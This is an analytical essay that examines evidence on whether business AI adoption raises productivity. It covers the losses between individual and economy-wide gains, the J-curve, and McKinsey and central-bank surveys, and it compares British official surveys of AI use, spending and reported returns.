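The first loss occurs between the task and the individual, because workers don't move the time they save to anything more valuable, and some of it becomes slack. Slack seems to have been the smaller problem in Denmark. In a survey from the statistics office, 85% of chatbot users said they spent saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure, though people may have been reluctant to admit to longer breaks. Respondents weren't asked whether the other tasks were more valuable.

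Individual gains are lost at the team level because everyone keeps their old role. In the example of the ten developers, five keep writing features that the other five have no time to check.

The next step is from the team to what Allas calls the function, a department such as finance or customer service. Here the savings are often too small and scattered to change how many people the department needs. If ten people each save 4% of their week, together they save two fifths of a job, but a manager cannot easily combine ten separate savings of an hour and a half. People also lose time when, out of caution, they keep checking work in which a mistake would hardly matter. Some savings are more concentrated. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American adults in summer 2026 in which 9% of workers said they save at least eight hours a week with AI, a full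 working day that a manager could put to other use. These workers account for more than half of all the hours reported saved.

At the fourth step, from function to firm, a department's efficiency gains can still do little for the firm. If the legal team spends a tenth less time on contracts but keeps its budget and staff, the product team that has been short of people for years gains no money or staff.

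The fifth step is from the firm to its market. A firm that has become better or cheaper should win business from its rivals, but customers face costs when they switch supplier, dislike risk and tend to stay with the one they have.

The last loss occurs between the market and the economy and is called *Baumol's disease*, after the economist William Baumol. As some industries become more productive, work and spending shift towards those that don't. Suppose half of a country's work is in software, where productivity grows by 4% a year, and half is in care homes, where it doesn't grow. Overall growth is then about 2%. If software firms then need fewer people and their share of work falls to a quarter, overall growth falls to about 1%, even though software productivity still grows by 4% a year.

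Allas doesn't estimate how much of the gain is lost at each step, so the ladder is more useful for finding where gains might be lost than for measuring the losses. It also mixes problems that managers can fix with others that they can't. For example, people may spend the money they save on software on care for their parents, which isn't a result of bad management.

### Redesigning work or moving resources

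TPI's main remedy is to redesign whole workflows. Allas agrees that this can be very valuable but thinks reallocation matters more, because at every step of the ladder somebody has to move time, money, people or customers to a better use.

The two remedies can produce similar results in a small team. The ten developers released 13 features a week after they got the AI tool. If they redesigned the work so that automated tests alone cleared the least risky third of features, the five checkers would have to check only the other two thirds, and the team could release 19 a week. Alternatively, two of the writers could become checkers. The three remaining writers would produce 18 features a week, and the seven checkers could handle them all. Either change would raise output far more than the tool did by itself, without requiring better AI.

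But if customers want only 13 features a week, redesigning the work lets fewer people produce them, and the firm gains only if it gives the others something else to do or stops paying them. Allas makes this point, and I think it is right for the many departments, such as payroll, whose output nobody wants more of. Reallocation is also harder than redesign, because redesign needs the agreement of the people in one workflow, while moving a budget means a manager loses it. Allas cites a survey in which a third of companies moved just 1% of their capital a year.

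Her larger argument is about reallocation between firms. In the US between 2011 and 2019, she writes, the growth of more productive firms added 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and the exit of less productive ones added another 0.5. Reallocation therefore accounted for nearly half of the total, about as much as firms' own improvement. Productivity growth among comparable UK firms in the same years was effectively zero. On these figures, firms' productivity gains are not necessarily lost in the wider economy, and reallocation can add to them.

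Allas does not name the research behind the figures or say which firms it covered. If 1.1 points were nearly half, total growth was above 2% a year, faster than in the American economy as a whole that decade, so the sample was probably a selected group of firms. The UK figure is a total with no breakdown, so it could reflect good British firms failing to take business from bad ones, or British firms not improving. All the figures predate ChatGPT, so they give a reason to expect AI gains to spread slowly through the UK economy but do not show that this has happened.

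### Delay or failure

A more hopeful explanation for weak results is that it is still early. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued that a major new technology first makes productivity look worse than it is, and later better than it is. To use such a technology, firms have to train people, rewrite procedures and try things that don't work. This work is an investment, because it creates know-how that will be useful for years. Statisticians count the hours spent on it but mostly don't count the know-how as something the firm has produced.

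The office in the earlier example produces £1,000,000 worth of services a year from 20,000 hours of work, or £50 an hour. In the first year with AI, its staff spend 1,000 hours reorganising, so it produces only £950,000. Measured productivity falls to £47.50 an hour, though the staff have worked as well as ever. In the second year they return to their normal work, and the new routines raise output to £1,080,000, or £54 an hour. Measured growth that year is almost 14%, which overstates the gain, since the office is only 8% more productive than when it started. On a graph, the dip followed by the rise looks like a J.

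Humlum and Vestergaard think some Danish workplaces may be at the bottom of such a curve, having spent on training, integration and oversight with little gain so far. They compare this with Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

A failed reorganisation also begins with a dip. An office that spends 1,000 hours on a system nobody ends up using has the same first year as one whose system succeeds. The theory is therefore useful only if it has a time limit. A fair test would compare firms that reorganised with similar firms that only bought licences. If the firms that reorganised aren't producing more per hour after several years, the money was wasted. In Denmark, workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots, supplied them and provided training did not differ from other workplaces in employment or total pay by the end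 of 2024. Two years is probably too short to judge, and employment and pay do not measure output.

Only some of the work that AI adds is likely to end. Of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described, about 26% were integration, such as adapting tools to the workplace, and most of that should be temporary. Another 35% were reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Those tasks recur for as long as the output needs review, so the time spent on them isn't an upfront investment. Better models may reduce them, but Gamble reports that Codreanu doesn't expect checking to disappear from science, at least in the short and medium term.

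Finally, if the J-curve is right, gains should grow as firms and workers become more experienced. This seems to have happened at the software company, where developers needed about nine months of use to double their output. But the models were improving during the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the effects of successive models. Demirer and colleagues studied people who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their gain stabilised over the summer of 2025, despite months of practice, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model in November. The researchers concluded that better models explained most of the improvement over time. If that is true more widely, firms that start late can catch up quickly, and a firm with poor results in 2025 may get better results in 2026 because its supplier has improved the model.

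## International surveys behind the report's company figures

The Productivity Institute (TPI) gives four figures for AI in companies, again without naming a source. It says 89% of organisations use AI somewhere, 46% have got beyond pilot projects, one in four has changed how work is done to make the most of AI, and 6% get at least 5% of their profits from it. All but the 46% match the latest yearly AI survey by the consultancy McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), published in August, two months before TPI's announcement. The 89% suggests that TPI used this edition, because the 2025 figure was 88%. The 6% was the same in both years.

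### Tracing the four figures

McKinsey ran the survey online from 4 May to 8 June 2026, and 1,719 people in 97 countries answered. McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's share of the world economy. British answers therefore make up about 3% of any result, and McKinsey does not publish them separately.

The 89% is the share of respondents who said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. A bank whose marketing team regularly drafts emails with a chatbot would count, even if nobody else there uses AI. TPI's wording, "somewhere in the business", is a fair paraphrase.

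TPI describes its "one in four" figure too broadly. In McKinsey's survey, one-quarter of respondents reported that their organisation had *fundamentally* redesigned workflows because of AI, which is a stricter test than having changed how work is done. A firm that has reorganised only its invoicing might well answer no. The quarter also excludes the most successful users of AI, nearly three-quarters of whom reported such a redesign. Including them raises the share to about 28% of respondents whose organisations use AI, so TPI's number is roughly right.

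The 6% are respondents McKinsey calls "AI high performers", who attribute at least 5% of their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a common measure of operating profit) to AI and describe the value from AI as "significant". TPI mentions only the profit condition, as does The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026), which cites the 2025 edition. Some respondents may have met the profit threshold without calling the value significant, so the share of firms that get at least 5% of their profits from AI could be higher than 6%. Tinkoff and colleagues do not give that share or print the question about profit.

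The group is also small, at 92 people, and the 5% threshold is easier to reach for firms with lower profit margins. Suppose a wholesaler and a software company each have sales of £100 million, and AI adds £300,000 a year to each firm's profit. If the wholesaler makes £4 million in profit and the software company makes £25 million, AI accounts for 7.5% of the wholesaler's profit and 1.2% of the software company's, so only the wholesaler passes the threshold.

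The origin of the 46% is unclear. McKinsey's nearest figure is 44%, the share of AI-using organisations that are "scaling" AI across the enterprise rather than experimenting or running pilots. That would be about 39% of all organisations, including those that don't use AI. TPI may have miscopied the 44% or used another survey.

One possible source of TPI's figure is a 2025 survey of 152 enterprises by a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Grow Enterprise AI Maturity for Bottom-Line Impact* (Woerner, 2025) sorts the companies into four stages, with 46% in the third, where they spread AI across the business after the pilot stage, and 18% in the fourth. That means 64% had got beyond pilots, so if this is TPI's source, "fewer than half" is wrong. The stages also don't show whether a company is still running pilots, because the MIT researchers assigned them from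 a score for how effectively the company uses AI to improve its operations, its customers' experience and its work with partners.

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) shows how much such figures depend on the question. Of the roughly 3,200 leaders surveyed, all directly involved in their companies' AI work, 25% said that at least 40% of their AI experiments had gone into production. A company with two successful AI systems and eight abandoned experiments would miss Deloitte's 40% threshold, but might truthfully tell McKinsey that it is scaling AI. McKinsey's numbers make it plausible that many organisations are still at the pilot stage, as TPI says, but the 46% figure is weak evidence until TPI gives its source.

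### Firm Data on AI

Yotzov and other economists ran a survey that asked more directly about productivity. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they put the same questions to executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They ran the survey through the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Sydney, partly because executives are more likely to answer a central bank.

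On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. The most common use was generating text with large language models, followed by creating visual content and processing data with machine learning. Larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI, while older firms and those with older directors were less likely to. Among executives, 75% expected their firms to be using AI in three years' time, only six percentage points more than the share of firms that already used it. If they are right, most of any future gain will have to come from existing users doing more with AI.

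Over the past three years, 89% of the executives had seen no effect from AI on labour productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee, and more than 90% had seen none on employment. (This 89% is unrelated to McKinsey's.) But the executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year.

The 1.4% has two parts. Executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, so sales per employee would change by roughly:

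(1 + 0.008) ÷ (1 − 0.007) − 1 = 1.5%

This is close to the 1.4% they gave, and the small difference could come from rounding and averaging. Nearly half of the expected gain would therefore come from employing fewer people, about 1.75 million fewer across the four countries by 2028, according to Yotzov and colleagues. American employees, who answered the same questions, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. TPI's case for the UK depends on AI helping workers more than it replaces them, which is closer to these employees' expectations than to their bosses'.

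American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, more than executives in Britain or either of the other two countries. Without the Americans, the average expected gain would be lower than the four-country figure of 1.4%.

There are reasons to take the forecasts seriously. Yotzov and colleagues argue that past trends are a poor guide to a technology changing this fast and that nobody can predict its effects on every industry, but that executives do know their own firms. The tools have also improved greatly since the start of the three years the executives were looking back on. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, however, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, and in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Of the 2026 respondents, 39% expected cuts in the coming year. These predictions are about jobs rather than productivity, but half of the forecast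 1.4% productivity gain also rests on predictions about jobs.

### One to two hours a week

TPI also says that most workers use AI for no more than one to two hours a week. The closest match is in *Firm Data on AI*, which reports average use of 1.5 hours a week. That figure is for the executives who answered the survey, mostly chief executives, finance directors and senior finance managers. More than two-thirds of them used AI in a typical week. Finance directors spend much of the day in meetings and may have colleagues to draft reports, so their use is a poor guide to that of programmers or support agents.

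An average also can't show what most people do. If two executives out of ten use AI for six hours a week and the other eight for twenty minutes, the average is about 1.5 hours, though none of them uses it for close to that long. TPI may instead have used the American employees' answers, in which case the figure describes workers, but only in the US and from a survey that ended in January 2026.

### Who answered

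The two surveys differ in almost everything that could affect their results.

| | Tinkoff and colleagues (McKinsey) | Yotzov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June 2026 | November 2025–January 2026 |
| Respondents | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries |
| Their jobs | All levels, from chief executives to staff who manage nobody | Mostly chief executives, finance directors and senior finance managers |
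| Organisation uses AI | 89% | 69% |
| Effect so far | 37% report some contribution to profit | 11% report an effect on sales per employee |

Firm size probably explains much of the difference in AI use. In McKinsey's survey, 36% of respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Very few firms are that big, and McKinsey weights the responses to correct for country but not for firm size. It classes every organisation below $1 billion as "smaller", so a manufacturer with 3,000 staff and a three-person design studio would be in the same group.

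The survey's mix of large and small firms affects the pilot figure. Among the billion-dollar organisations, 54% of respondents said they were scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with one-third at smaller ones. If the survey had included large and small firms in their true proportions, the overall share would be close to one-third, and probably lower, since the very smallest firms tend to use AI least. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses official British survey data in which 24% of firms with fewer than ten staff use AI, compared with 44% of those with 250 or more. McKinsey itself writes that most British businesses are not yet adopting AI to improve their productivity, which makes it hard to justify applying its global 89% figure to the UK.

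But counting every firm equally would also be misleading for national productivity. A supermarket chain with 100,000 employees affects national output per hour far more than a corner shop does, so a survey full of large companies may give a better picture of where a large share of people work than of the typical firm. This becomes a problem when TPI writes "organisations" or "firms" without saying which kind. McKinsey also counts respondents rather than firms, so a bank counts three times if three of its managers answer.

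Estrada (2026), reporting McKinsey's results in *Fortune*, wrote that employees overwhelmingly say AI makes them more productive, based on the 80% of respondents using AI in their jobs who said so. But 72% of the people who answered that question were senior managers or above, and 44% were chief executives or held other top posts. The share was similar at every level of seniority, so the result probably doesn't just reflect enthusiasm among senior staff, though the figure for people without management duties comes from only 195 respondents, spread over much of the world.

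### What an executive can know about profit

Many of McKinsey's respondents are poorly placed to judge what share of profit comes from AI. A marketing specialist may know that the department now produces twice as many adverts, but not how much they added to operating profit. The respondents in *Firm Data on AI* are better placed because finance directors see the accounts, but the accounts don't show AI's share of profit either.

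Suppose the wholesaler's profit rises from £4 million to £4.4 million in the year it gives its sales staff an AI assistant. In the same year, fuel gets cheaper and a rival closes. The finance director can only guess how much of the extra £400,000 came from AI, because that depends on what profit would have been without the assistant. If the firm had instead used AI to replace a translation agency that charged £300,000 a year, the gain would be much easier to measure, because the firm would know what it had stopped paying. Executives are therefore likely to notice AI's benefit when it removes a cost and to miss it when it makes everybody slightly better at their jobs.

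If a firm's sales per employee go up or down by 5% in an ordinary year, its executives can't detect a gain of 0.5%. They can then reasonably answer "no effect" when they mean that they noticed none. Some of the nine in ten executives who reported no effect on productivity probably work at firms that had a small one. Executives can also err in the other direction. A director who argued for an expensive AI system has a motive to believe it is working, and may overrate it, as the programmers Becker and colleagues studied did.

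The 6% that McKinsey classes as high performers were twice as likely as others to say that their organisation had defined processes for measuring the impact of AI. Measurement may partly explain what separates them from the rest. Well-run firms may both measure more and gain more, but firms without such processes may also have gained something and been unable to report it.

These difficulties help to explain why 37% of respondents reported a profit contribution in one survey while only 11% reported a productivity effect in the other. Part of the gap is due to firms that don't use AI. Excluding them raises the 11% to about 16%, still less than half of McKinsey's figure. Profit and sales per employee also don't always move together. Dropping the translation agency raises the wholesaler's profit but leaves its sales per employee unchanged, because the translators were never its employees. A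 firm can also become more productive without increasing its profit if it passes the whole gain to customers through lower prices. TPI's 6% is therefore evidence about which firms profit from AI, and only indirectly about productivity.

### What the consultancies sell

Tinkoff and Van der Veken are both global leaders of QuantumBlack, the AI arm of McKinsey, which advises companies on how to use AI. They conclude that organisations that transform the business will do better than those that only adopt tools, and McKinsey sells help with such transformations. Deloitte sells similar advice. The centre behind the 46% candidate is part of a university, but its member organisations, including the consultancies PwC and Cognizant, fund its research. Gartner, whose results appear below, sells research and advice both to companies that buy technology and to companies that make it.

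This interest gives more reason to doubt McKinsey's explanation for the flat profit figures than the figures themselves. The survey asked about a list of practices that McKinsey already recommends, such as having a "transformation office", and found that successful users follow more of them. The results could not include practices that were not on the list.

Britain's Economic and Social Research Council, which also funds TPI, funded *Firm Data on AI* along with the Smith Richardson Foundation and Stanford Impact Labs. None of the three sells AI or advice on using it. *Firm Data on AI* is the better of the two surveys for judging whether AI has raised productivity, because of both who funded it and who answered it.

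### Whether returns are improving

McKinsey's two latest surveys give some support to TPI's headline claim that investment is running ahead of returns. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of AI-using organisations that were scaling AI rose from 38% to 44%, and the share of respondents whose organisations use it in three or more functions rose from 51% to 56%. Among billion-dollar organisations, 40% were scaling AI agents, up from 27%. Yet the share of respondents reporting any contribution to profit from AI stayed at about 37%, and the share of high performers at about 6%. Most respondents still expected to spend more in the next year.

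Some coverage was more positive. Kelly (2026), in the IT Pro trade site article *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*, reported McKinsey as saying that AI is "finally paying off" for enterprises. Respondents most often mentioned lower costs in supply chains, customer service and manufacturing, and even some who saw no effect on their whole organisation's profit saw a financial benefit in particular functions. This is consistent with Allas's argument that savings get lost between the department and the firm. The department results don't show an improvement on earlier years, because McKinsey changed how it asked about departments in 2026.

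A flat share could still hide some improvement. If AI added 1% to a company's profit in 2025 and 3% in 2026, the company is among the 37% in both years and among the 6% in neither. The survey is also too small to detect modest changes. Even if the respondents were a random sample, a change between the two years could be due to chance unless it exceeded about 1.6 percentage points for the high performers' share, or about 3.3 points for the 37%. The number of high performers could therefore have grown by a quarter without the survey detecting it.

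About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Michael Chui, who also co-wrote the survey, says that companies' use of tokens (the small units of text by which suppliers charge) has grown faster than the price per token has fallen. High performers hit cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as others did.

Gartner's figures from October 2026 look worse. Only 3% of organisations had achieved their "desired cost savings" through productivity gains from AI, and more than a third of AI projects had run over budget (Kelly, *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point*, 2026). The headline described the first result as 3% of companies having "recorded cost savings", which is a different claim. A company that hoped to save £2 million and saved £1 million has recorded savings but is not among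 the 3%. Gartner's number measures returns against what companies hoped for, so it can stay low while savings grow if companies also raise their targets.

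## British surveys of AI use, spending and results

The government's AI adoption survey comes closest to testing TPI's headline claim on British data. Between 7 January and 21 April 2026, interviewers for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade telephoned 3,503 businesses, a sample designed to represent UK firms. They held longer follow-up interviews with 50 of them, and the researchers wrote case studies of seven organisations, including a hotel, a coach company and a small fashion retailer.

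The survey repeats one from early 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned both, and its *AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports the results of the first. That survey covered 3,500 businesses, nearly all of them private firms with at least five staff. Interviewers asked to speak to the person responsible for technology, who may not know about colleagues using ChatGPT without telling anyone, so the survey measures only the AI use a firm knows about.

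### How many firms use AI

*Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share of firms using at least one kind of AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. A change that large between two samples of 3,500 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Use was highest in information and communication, at 61%, and reached 52% among larger firms. The share of firms that considered AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38%.

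The Office for National Statistics, or ONS, also asks about AI in its fortnightly business survey. *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (July 2026) puts use at 35% of firms with ten or more staff, up from 12% in late 2023. A third figure, 46%, comes from the Resolution Foundation's *Forget the hype and gloom*, a think tank's summary of its research on British productivity. The foundation's dates match those of the ONS survey, which is very probably its source. (TPI's figure for organisations that have got beyond pilots is also 46%, but it measures something else.)

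| | Government survey | ONS | Resolution Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 32% | 35% | 46% |
| Date | January–April 2026 | 15–28 June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Size of firm | 5 or more staff | 10 or more staff | Not stated |
| What counts as use | Any of several broad kinds of AI, including pilots | Any technology on a list | Probably the ONS list |
| Main sectors left out | Public administration, education, health | Public services, finance, farming, energy | Not stated |

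In the government column, the entries for wording and sectors describe the 2025 wave.

Firm size is enough to explain the gap between 32% and 35%. The ONS rate for firms with fewer than ten staff is 28%, so a survey that starts at five staff should produce a rate between 28% and 35%. The survey dates could also explain the gap, because the ONS rate has risen by about 0.7 percentage points a month since late 2023, which adds two or three points between the middle of the government's fieldwork and late June.

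The 46% is harder to explain. The foundation may have given large firms more weight, but even among firms with 250 or more staff, the ONS rate is only 49%. If the other firms averaged 35%, large firms would need almost four-fifths of the weight for the result to reach 46%. Or the foundation may have left out firms that weren't sure whether they used AI, which would turn 35% into 46% if about a quarter of firms were unsure. Until the foundation's method is clear, 35% is the safer figure for how many firms use AI, at least among those with ten or more staff.

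Estimates of AI use also depend on who answers the survey. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 71% of the UK firms used AI, about twice the ONS rate. The ONS suggests that senior executives take a broad view of whether anyone in the firm uses any AI technology, while other surveys measure more direct use. Workers also report high use, with 55% saying they use AI for work or education. Some of them are students or self-employed, but others must be employees whose firms said they didn't use AI.

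### How deeply they use it

Most firms that use AI use it lightly. In June 2026 the ONS directly asked firms how extensively they use AI for the first time, and only 10% of AI-using firms with ten or more staff said they used it extensively. The Resolution Foundation's "one in twenty" is consistent with this, because it is a share of all firms. The Foundation puts the share of firms using AI at 46%, and 10% of that is roughly one in twenty. Only 15% of firms using AI told the ONS that more than half of their employees use it in their daily work.

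Among firms using AI, 17% of those with fewer than ten staff reported extensive use, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. If one partner in a two-person design studio uses AI all day, half the firm does. A large company needs hundreds of users to reach the same share, and the person filling in the form may not know how many there are. Large firms were much more likely to answer that they weren't sure.

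The ONS also tracks how many AI technologies each AI-using firm has. The average has risen only from 1.4 to 1.6 since late 2023, which the ONS takes as a sign that AI has transformed few of these firms. That is probably true, but the number of technologies is weak evidence for it. A firm that used a language model for occasional emails in 2023 and now runs its whole customer service on one would still count as using one technology.

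Asking firms how often they use AI can overstate how widely their staff use it. In the government's 2025 wave, 53% of AI-using firms said they used it "constantly", and another 27% at least once a week. But on average only 30% of their staff used it, and at more than a third of the firms, no more than 10% did. A firm of forty people could truthfully answer "constantly" if one marketing assistant used ChatGPT for all their writing. The 2026 results suggest that AI is still mostly a tool for office tasks. Ingham reports that text generation is particularly common and that firms use AI, or plan to, mainly in administration (81%) and marketing (71%). Only 14% of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations.

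### What firms spend

Many British firms use AI without buying it. In the 2025 wave, 27% of AI users had spent nothing on it in 2024. DSIT suggests they were using free tools, or AI built into software they already had. According to the ONS, free software was still the most common way to get AI in several industries in June 2026, including manufacturing, retail and hospitality.

DSIT's spending question went to firms that used AI or planned to. The right-hand column leaves out those that did not know.

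| Spending on AI in 2024 | All asked | Firms that could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 48% |
| Less than £1,000 | 11% | 17% |
| £1,000 to £9,999 | 16% | 25% |
| £10,000 or more | 7% | 11% |
| Don't know | 35% | – |

DSIT gives an average of £19,000 and a median of £2,000 among firms "able to provide a figure". Both figures must exclude firms that spent nothing, because almost half of the firms that could answer gave zero, and a median that included them would be well below £1,000. Including them lowers the average to about £10,000.

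A few firms account for most British spending on AI. About four-fifths of the firms that spent anything spent less than £10,000. Even if each of these had spent the maximum for its band, the remaining fifth, about one in fourteen of the firms that used AI or planned to, would account for more than 70% of the total. Whether British spending on AI pays off therefore depends largely on this small group.

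Of the firms in the survey that gave a cost, 73% said their spending on AI had grown by more than 20% in five years. This figure is not very informative, because most of these firms were probably spending little or nothing on AI five years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. The 73% would include a firm that went from a £100 subscription to a £200 one, as well as a firm that went from nothing to £1 million.

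In both waves, 65% of firms expected their AI budget to grow. In 2025 the share ranged from 58% of the smallest firms to 82% of the largest, and only 1% of all firms expected a cut. The most common plan for the following year was buying ready-made AI applications (65%), while 42% of firms planned to retrain or develop staff. This gives some support to TPI's complaint that firms invest too little in people, as does the ONS finding that only 11% of firms with ten or more staff had given AI training to more than half of their workforce. But these figures count firms rather than money spent, so they don't distinguish a one-hour webinar from a six-month course.

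### What firms report getting back

In 2026, 24% of firms using AI said it had reduced their operating costs, 64% saw no immediate effect and 9% said their costs had risen. Half reported a modest increase in productivity, so at least half of the firms with higher productivity did not report lower costs. This can happen when staff get more done for the same pay.

When asked about productivity in the 2025 wave, many firms were probably thinking only of the staff who use AI, or of the tasks they use it for. Of the firms using AI, 24% put the increase in their employees' overall productivity at less than 10%, 16% at 10–19% and another 16% at 20% or more. Taking the middle of each band, and 25% for the top one, gives an average gain of about 8%. Since only 30% of staff used AI, each user would have had to become about 27% more productive across the whole job to produce that gain. That is nearly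 twice the gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured at the support company, where the assistant helped with most of what the agents did.

In the same wave, 12% of AI users reported higher revenue since adopting AI and 77% reported no change. Of the 85 firms asked about an increase, 16% thought AI had caused it "to a great extent", or about 2% of all AI users. Many firms said in the longer interviews that they had no formal way of measuring AI's effect on revenue or productivity. A firm whose staff numbers and revenue are both unchanged has not raised its sales per employee, even if its technology manager thinks AI has saved time.

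The share of AI users reporting higher productivity seems to have fallen from 56% in 2025 to half in 2026. If "half" means exactly 50%, the six-point drop is slightly more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. The question's wording can make a much bigger difference. In 2025, 75% of firms using AI chose improved workforce productivity when interviewers read out a list of possible effects, compared with the 56% of the same firms that reported an increase when asked to put a percentage on it.

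If the fall is real, it probably wasn't caused by new users who were still learning. In 2025, 60% of the firms using text generation had started within the past year, and another 15% were still running pilots. If few firms gave up AI, about half of the users in 2026 had been using it for at least a year, so as a group they were probably more experienced than the users of 2025.

Lighter use among newer adopters is a better explanation for the fall from 56% to 50% in the share of users reporting gains. Firms with an obvious use for AI, such as software companies and marketing agencies, tended to adopt it early, while a builder or restaurant that starts later may use it only for a few emails. If 56% of the earlier users still report gains, a rate of 44% among the newcomers would bring the average down to 50%. The 2025 wave gives some support for this explanation. Among firms where more than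 half of staff used AI, 19% reported higher revenue, compared with 10% of the others. However, part of that difference could arise because firms that do well out of AI have a reason to give it to more people.

Despite this fall, among all firms, including those that don't use AI, the share reporting higher productivity rose from about 9% to 16%, because so many more now use it. The 16% is not far from the result of Yotzov and colleagues, who found that about one in ten executives across four countries had seen an effect. The British officials' findings are much closer to the international economists' than they seem, because the officials' figure of one half leaves out the firms that don't use AI.

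### What holds firms back

Firms in the 2026 government survey most often cited a lack of skills, expertise or understanding of what AI could do for them as a barrier, including 67% of AI users and 78% of those planning to adopt it. Among firms that don't use AI, 65% said there was no clear business case or proven return.

The ONS found far fewer barriers to AI adoption. In its survey, 41% of firms with ten or more staff reported none. Lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers, but only about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 staff reported it, the highest share of any size group. Much of the difference between the surveys comes from their questions. The ONS asked what had prevented or delayed adoption in the last three months, while the government's 2025 survey asked AI users about any barrier they had faced in the past. A firm that struggled to find its first use for AI in 2023 but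 has had no trouble since would therefore report a barrier to the government but not to the ONS.

In line with TPI's argument, firms in both surveys cite skills more often than cost as a barrier to using AI. But most of the roughly two-thirds of British firms that don't use AI say they can't yet see how it would pay, which doesn't fit the report's headline.

### Managers

A poll of more than 1,000 UK managers by the Chartered Management Institute, a professional body, also points to widespread but small gains. In 2026, 70% said AI was improving productivity at their organisation and 26% saw no gain, according to National Technology News' *UK businesses failing to see AI gains finds CMI study*. Only 5% called the gains "transformational".

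The 70% is higher than the government's one half, but the institute, like McKinsey, counted people rather than firms, so large employers probably influence the result much more. This would also help explain why 68% said their organisation was still testing AI, when only 15% of the firms using text generation in the government's 2025 survey were still piloting it. A small firm signs up for ChatGPT and starts using it, whereas a bank runs trials first. A bank can also be testing one tool while thousands of its staff use another, so an organisation that is still testing AI may already be using it in everyday work.

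The institute exists to promote good management, and the chair of its AI advisory council, Jacky Wright, concludes from the survey that AI adoption is "a management challenge". Wright also says that businesses are "investing at pace" but that technology alone won't transform them, which is close to TPI's headline. The survey doesn't show that spending is growing faster than returns, but it offers some evidence that technology alone isn't enough. Although 64% of senior leaders encourage their teams to experiment with AI, only 13% of managers strongly agree that senior leaders use it themselves.

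### Surveys by companies with something to sell

Surveys by companies that sell AI tend to find much higher AI use than official surveys do. ITPro's *OpenAI says AI tools are paying dividends for small businesses* reports an OpenAI survey in which eight in ten small businesses in the UK, and 93% in London, use AI tools. The ONS rate is 28% for firms with fewer than ten staff and only 49% for the largest. In *Britain's AI ambitions are growing, but are businesses keeping pace?*, Worsfold, an economist at the software company Intuit, presents an Intuit survey in which 43% of businesses said AI had increased their revenue. In the 2025 wave of the government's survey, only 12% of AI users reported any increase in revenue, whatever the cause.

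A motive to find high numbers is only part of the explanation. The insurer Simply Business, which has much less reason to promote AI, found that 47% of small firms use it, up from 22% a year earlier (Salivio, *UK small firms' AI use more than doubles in a year*, 2026). The British Chambers of Commerce found 54% in research with the technology company Atos (IT Brief UK, *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged*, 2026). About 94% of its respondents were small or medium-sized. Firms that join a chamber of commerce or volunteer for a survey about AI are probably more interested in new technology than the average firm. The official surveys have this problem too, since only 27% of firms replied to the ONS, but official statisticians publish the response rate, the questions and the sectors they left out, so readers can judge how much it matters.

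A seller also decides what to ask and which answers to publicise. Snowflake, which sells a platform for storing and analysing data, commissioned YouGov to survey 500 senior decision-makers. Horton (2026), in *UK public sector cautious on AI productivity gains despite investment, research finds*, reports that 23% said their organisations had productivity gains from AI at scale, and 45% had benefits only in pilots or narrow uses. These results are unflattering for AI, but the main obstacles included poor data, which Snowflake offers to fix, while only 19% of respondents named the technology itself. Hale (2026), in *UK firms are spending more on AI than ever before*, covers research from SAP, which sells business software, including systems for managing business data. According to Hale, firms also think data is holding them back.

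According to TechRound, the web host IONOS found that 29% of small businesses planned to spend nothing on AI in 2026, while about 36% gave priority to online visibility, including websites. All these obstacles and priorities may be real. YouGov is a reputable pollster, and poor data does make AI less useful. But, as with McKinsey's list of practices, a seller has little reason to ask about a problem its products can't solve, such as having no need for AI. Lack of need was the most common barrier in the government's 2025 survey, at 71% of firms.

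### Spending against returns

TPI's headline compares two rates of growth, so testing it requires at least two measurements of each quantity. The government's two survey waves allow a rough test. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of all firms expecting a bigger AI budget rose from about 14% to 25%, assuming the budget question went to both AI users and planners in each wave. The share reporting higher productivity rose from about 9% to 16%. Both shares grew by a factor of about 1.8, so by this measure, reported gains kept pace with planned spending.

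The number of firms is a poor guide to the amount of money spent, so this is not evidence against the headline. A small group of firms accounts for most of the spending. If those firms tripled their budgets in 2026 and got nothing for it, the national return would collapse, but the shares of firms would hardly change. Budgets are also only intentions, and a finance director who expects to spend more next year may decide against it after seeing this year's bill.

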